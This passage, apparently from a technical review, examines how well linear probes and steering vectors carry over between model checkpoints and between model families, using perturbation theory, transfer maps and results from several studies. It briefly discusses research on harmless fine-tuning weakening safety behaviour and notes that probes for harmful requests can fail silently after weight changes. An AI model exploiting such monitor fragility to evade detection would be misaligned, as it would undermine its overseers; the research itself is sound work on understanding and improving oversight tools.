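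The bound would be useful only as a forecast, since anyone who has M′ can compute the new direction. A forecast requires a limit on ‖M′ − M‖ before running the new model on the pairs. In principle, the weight changes could provide this limit. If training changes a layer's matrix by ΔW, the layer's output for an input x changes by at most ‖ΔW‖‖x‖. But the inputs to later layers also change, and adding up the worst case for every layer soon gives a limit too large to be useful. A bound on the angle also doesn't bound the loss of accuracy, as the 8° example shows.

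Nobody appears to have tested an eigengap bound on probes across checkpoints. The closest attempt is Duan's model for predicting which probes will fail. Its inputs include the distance between the class averages and the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, but no eigengap. Adding these and other measurements of the activations and the probe raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC from 0.68 to 0.70. Most of the predictive power came from the concept, the layer and the type of update.

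A proper test would measure ‖M′ − M‖, the eigengap, the rotation and the share kept across many concepts and updates. The control directions suggest that the rotation may not vary much between concepts within one update. If so, the eigengap could explain little of the sevenfold difference between Duan's most and least fragile probes.

### Davis–Kahan in the space of parameters

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, do apply the Davis–Kahan theorem to fine-tuning, but to a different matrix. They want to explain why harmless training, such as on maths problems, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Their matrix is the Fisher information

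F(θ) = E[∇ log p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x)ᵀ]

where θ now stands for all the model's parameters, ∇ is the gradient with respect to them, and p(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Its leading eigenvectors are the combinations of weight changes that most affect the model's responses to safety-related prompts.

According to Springer and colleagues, the first steps of harmless fine-tuning are nearly perpendicular to these sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training loss bends the path towards them. F also changes during fine-tuning, so its leading eigenvectors rotate. Their paper uses the Davis–Kahan theorem to argue that this rotation affects only the constants in the results.

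The paper's experiments don't test that bound. In them, a few eigenvalues dominated approximations to F for individual weight matrices, and a score for the overlap between a weight change and F mostly distinguished harmful from harmless training data. The score worked for full fine-tuning but not clearly for LoRA. The paper's main theoretical claim is that the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time t, but the proof doesn't establish this because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

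Even with a tight bound on the eigenvectors of F, we couldn't tell whether a probe still works. Those eigenvectors have one entry for each of the model's billions of parameters, and they describe which weight changes would alter its behaviour. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, one for each coordinate of the activation. Under the rotation symmetry that Elhage and colleagues described, rotating the residual stream and the weight matrices together would leave every refusal unchanged, but an old probe for harmful requests could fall to chance accuracy.

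## Do steering vectors carry over to other checkpoints and models?

Rotating the residual stream would break both old probes and old steering vectors. The steering vectors also depend on the later layers, which further training may have changed.

### Steerability appears partway through pretraining

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered pretraining checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they took the differences between activations for scenarios about one emotion and activations for scenarios about others. They added the first principal component of these differences to the top ten layers, then had ChatGPT score how strongly the responses expressed the emotion.

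The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Steering toward sadness, surprise and disgust emerged later, and the results were still inconclusive at the end of training. Before the anger vector worked, the model could already express anger when prompted, so the early failures don't mean it lacked the concept.

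At layer 28, the cosine between vectors from different checkpoints dropped suddenly near the point where the emotion became steerable. The drop tended to come earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier. This suggests that a new direction replaced the old one.

Perturbation theory offers a possible mechanism. She and colleagues found that the first principal component explained about as much variance as each of the next few early in pretraining, but much more later. When eigenvalues are that close, a small change can make one overtake another and turn the leading eigenvector by up to 90°. However, they show the shares of variance at only six stages, too few to tell whether the cosine dropped when two eigenvalues crossed. The arbitrary sign of a principal component could also lower the cosine. Repeating the comparison with mean differences would avoid both problems.

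It is also uncertain when in training steering starts to work. The study used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, so a search over strengths might have found an effect earlier. ChatGPT scored each response against one from the steered final chat model, which counted as a 10, so the scores may favour later checkpoints. The study also briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on conversations, because the raw checkpoints often replied with unrelated text. Multiple-choice reasoning tests, which need no judge, gave similar results. Steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones.

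### Swapping vectors between related checkpoints

Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same weights, so their activations have roughly the same coordinates and a vector can be copied directly from one to another. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, did this with vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning on maths problems, keeping the model's own weights fixed, instead of computing mean differences.

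They then inserted the vectors from a donor model into a recipient of the same size and family. Scores are averages over six maths benchmarks, and the relative gain is

(score with donor's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with own vectors − score without vectors)

A gain of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they do harm. The last column gives the denominator in points.

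| Recipient | Vectors from base model | Vectors from instruction-tuned model | Vectors from maths model | Points gained with own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 3.1 |
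| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.28 | – | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 1.00 | – | 18.4 |

Most of the borrowed vectors helped, but the relative gains can be misleading when the denominator is small. The −0.34 represents a drop of only one point, from 35.8 to 34.8. The 0.55 in the same row represents a rise of 1.7 points. The opposite transfer, from the instruction-tuned model to the base model, has a lower relative gain of 0.36 but a larger rise of 8.7 points.

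Some of the transferred benefit may have little to do with reasoning. Sinii and colleagues sampled each token from the model's probabilities. Always choosing the most probable token instead raised the unsteered 7B maths model's score from 14.3 to 24.8, above the 23.4 it reached with the base model's vectors. A vector that only made the model's predictions less random could therefore account for the whole gain from the transferred vectors.

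The prompt format also matters. The 0.74 for Llama was measured with both models using the same template. When the instruction-tuned model used a different one, it scored 11.7 with the base model's vectors and 11.8 without them, possibly because some of these vectors mainly affect how an answer begins. In a separate experiment on the 7B maths model, a vector trained only for the last layer mostly promoted the opening word "To". Adding that word to the prompt recovered about three-quarters of the vector's benefit.

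### Two rules for carrying directions between models

Separately trained models don't share coordinates, and their activations may not even have the same number of entries. To connect model A to model B, researchers run the same texts through both and fit a linear map with an offset:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

They fit a second map in the other direction:

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

Suppose an affine map takes model A's activation h_A to M h_A + b in model B's activation space. Adding a steering vector v to h_A changes the mapped activation from M h_A + b to M h_A + Mv + b. The offset b cancels in the difference, so the steering vector for B is Mv.

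A probe w turns an activation into a score. To apply A's probe to an activation from B, we first map the activation back to A:

w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant doesn't affect the AUC.

The table applies both rules to the direction (1, 1), with N equal to the exact inverse of M.

| Map from A to B | As a steering vector | As a probe | Angle between them |
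|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0° |
| Double both coordinates | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0° |
| Multiply the first coordinate by 4 | (4, 1) | (0.25, 1) | 62° |

The rules for steering vectors and probes agree when the map is a rotation, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose. When the map stretches space unevenly, the probe needs a smaller weight on the stretched coordinate to cancel the stretch. For example, suppose the map from A to B multiplies the first coordinate by 4. The probe (1, 1) gives the activations (2, 3) and (3, 2) a score of 5 in A. In B they become (8, 3) and (12, 2), and the probe (0.25, 1) still gives both a score of 5. Using the steering vector (4, 1) as a probe would give them 35 and 50.

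With an exact map, the mean difference μ becomes Mμ and Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, so the discriminant Σ⁻¹μ becomes NᵀΣ⁻¹μ. This is why, in the earlier change of units, the mean difference's first coordinate grew while the discriminant's first weight shrank.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation in a space based on their Jacobians. If the same were true of ordinary activations, the choice of rule would hardly matter.

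### Probes and steering vectors across three model families

Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from their probing and steering tests. They fitted each map between models by ridge regression on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, without concept labels. They scored a transferred probe by how far its AUC exceeded 0.5, as a fraction of the same excess for the target model's own probe. They scored a transferred mean difference by its steering effect, as a fraction of the effect of the target's own mean difference when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

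The table gives these shares, with the result of using the wrong rule in brackets.

| Transfer | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: mean difference | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 (0.62) | 0.64 (0.61) | 0.89 (0.84) | 0.93 (0.85) |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 (0.10) | 0.44 (0.30) | 0.86 (−0.10) | 0.72 (0.32) |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 (0.74) | 0.54 (0.39) | 0.91 (0.86) | 0.65 (0.45) |
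| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 (0.10) | 0.53 (0.21) | 0.91 (0.17) | 0.70 (0.28) |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 (0.83) | 0.62 (−0.13) | 0.91 (0.86) | 0.70 (0.05) |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 (0.87) | 0.69 (−0.03) | 0.91 (0.85) | 0.81 (0.07) |

The correct rule did better in all 24 comparisons. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of its effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

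The evidence that probes transfer better is weaker than that count suggests. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a share of at least 0.8 strong and one below 0.5 weak. By those criteria, nine cases are inconclusive, mostly because the share for the mean difference fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The 12 cases also involve only three models, so they aren't independent.

AUC also makes the transferred probes look better, because it changes little near its maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the AUCs into class separations, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of their separation. In nine cases, including all six for truthfulness, that was still more than the mean difference kept. But this compares two different quantities, the separation between classes for the probes and the change in the model's output for the mean difference.

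A transferred vector can steer well without resembling the target model's own vector. For sentiment, the mean differences carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but they produced 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's own vector has the large, useless component mentioned earlier, which the transferred vectors probably lack. So even a tight bound on the angle between the two vectors wouldn't be enough to predict how well the transferred one steers.

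### Transfer within a model family

Models from one family usually share a tokenizer and similar training data, which should make them easier to map onto each other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. Stitching means running the early layers of one model, mapping the resulting activation into another model's activation space, and running that model's later layers on it. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty for failing to recover an activation after mapping it there and back.

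They also used the maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, which need both rules. The encoder detects features, so its weights follow the probe rule. The decoder writes features back into the activation, so its directions follow the steering rule.

Probes trained on Pythia 70M and transferred to Pythia 160M were about as accurate, on average across eight classification tasks, as probes trained on the larger model. Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that make a model reply in a particular language and transferred them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the target model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. The probe and steering tests used different models, so we can't tell from them whether probes or steering vectors transfer better.

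Bello, Das and colleagues (*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, 2025) transferred mean-difference vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on the multiple-choice tasks that Tan and colleagues used. At each steering strength, they compared the logit differences produced by the transferred vectors with those produced by 9B's own vectors. For most tasks, the two sets were highly correlated across questions and close in value.

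This evidence is weaker than it appears, because at a strength of zero both sets of answers would come from the same unsteered model, so the correlation would be exactly 1 and the error zero for any pair of vectors. Comparing the two steerability slopes would be more informative. In a test on free text, the transferred and native vectors had similar effects, but the test used only 15 responses at each strength.

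Bello and colleagues give the formula Mv + b for a transferred vector, where b is the map's offset. The offset should cancel, and including it adds the same vector to every concept's transferred vector. If Mv is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), the result points 45° away from Mv. Their results suggest that the offset did little damage, perhaps because it was short compared with Mv. They also note that another group found mixed or negative results for linear maps with an offset.

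*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found in its steering tests that learning which layers correspond across models worked much better than pairing layers at the same relative depth.

### How should the conditioning of the map affect transfer?

A map's condition number is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and 4 for the uneven stretch in the example. Suppose a steering vector should be (0, 1), but sampling error makes it (0.1, 1), which is 6° off. The stretch turns this estimate into (0.4, 1), which is 22° off. For probes, the stretch magnifies errors in vectors along the other axis. A probe that should be (1, 0) but is estimated as (1, 0.1) becomes (0.25, 0.1), which is also 22° off.

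If the reverse map is exact, the transferred probe gives every text the same score in B as the original probe gave it in A, so the larger angle doesn't make the probe less accurate. The error in a transferred steering vector may do more harm in B than it did in A, because the vector's effect depends on how B's later layers respond to the extra 0.4 along the first axis.

Researchers have to estimate the maps, so the conditioning of the activations matters too. Along an axis where the squares of A's centred activations sum to s, ridge regression with penalty α keeps on average a fraction s/(s + α) of the forward map's true effect. If s is a ninth of α, only 10% remains. The estimated forward map therefore loses much of any steering vector that lies along directions where activations on neutral text vary little.

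The reverse map shrinks a probe's weights along B's low-variance axes in the same way, but this can make the probe more reliable, just as the probe's own ridge term can. This might help explain why probes transferred better than mean differences, though these experiments don't test that explanation.

None of these studies reports its maps' condition numbers or singular values. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the concept texts, so some of the lost steering effect may come from poor maps rather than real differences between the models. But explained variance is a poor guide to conditioning, because a map can explain most of the variance and still be badly wrong along low-variance axes.

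The paper's control tests give indirect evidence that some of the maps involving Gemma probably stretch space very unevenly. A map restricted to rotations (apart from the difference in dimensions) transferred probes about as well as the ridge map in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, both for sentiment into Gemma, the probe's share was 0.57 and 0.76 with the restricted map, compared with 0.86 and 0.91 with the ridge map. Using the steering rule for probes also failed in every transfer into Gemma. The steering and probe rules would have given similar results if the fitted maps were close to rotations and inverted each other.

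Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the rotation-only map. Doing so would show how much the uneven stretching matters for steering. One could also test whether poor conditioning explains the lost effect by measuring how much of each mean difference lies along directions that the ridge map nearly erases.
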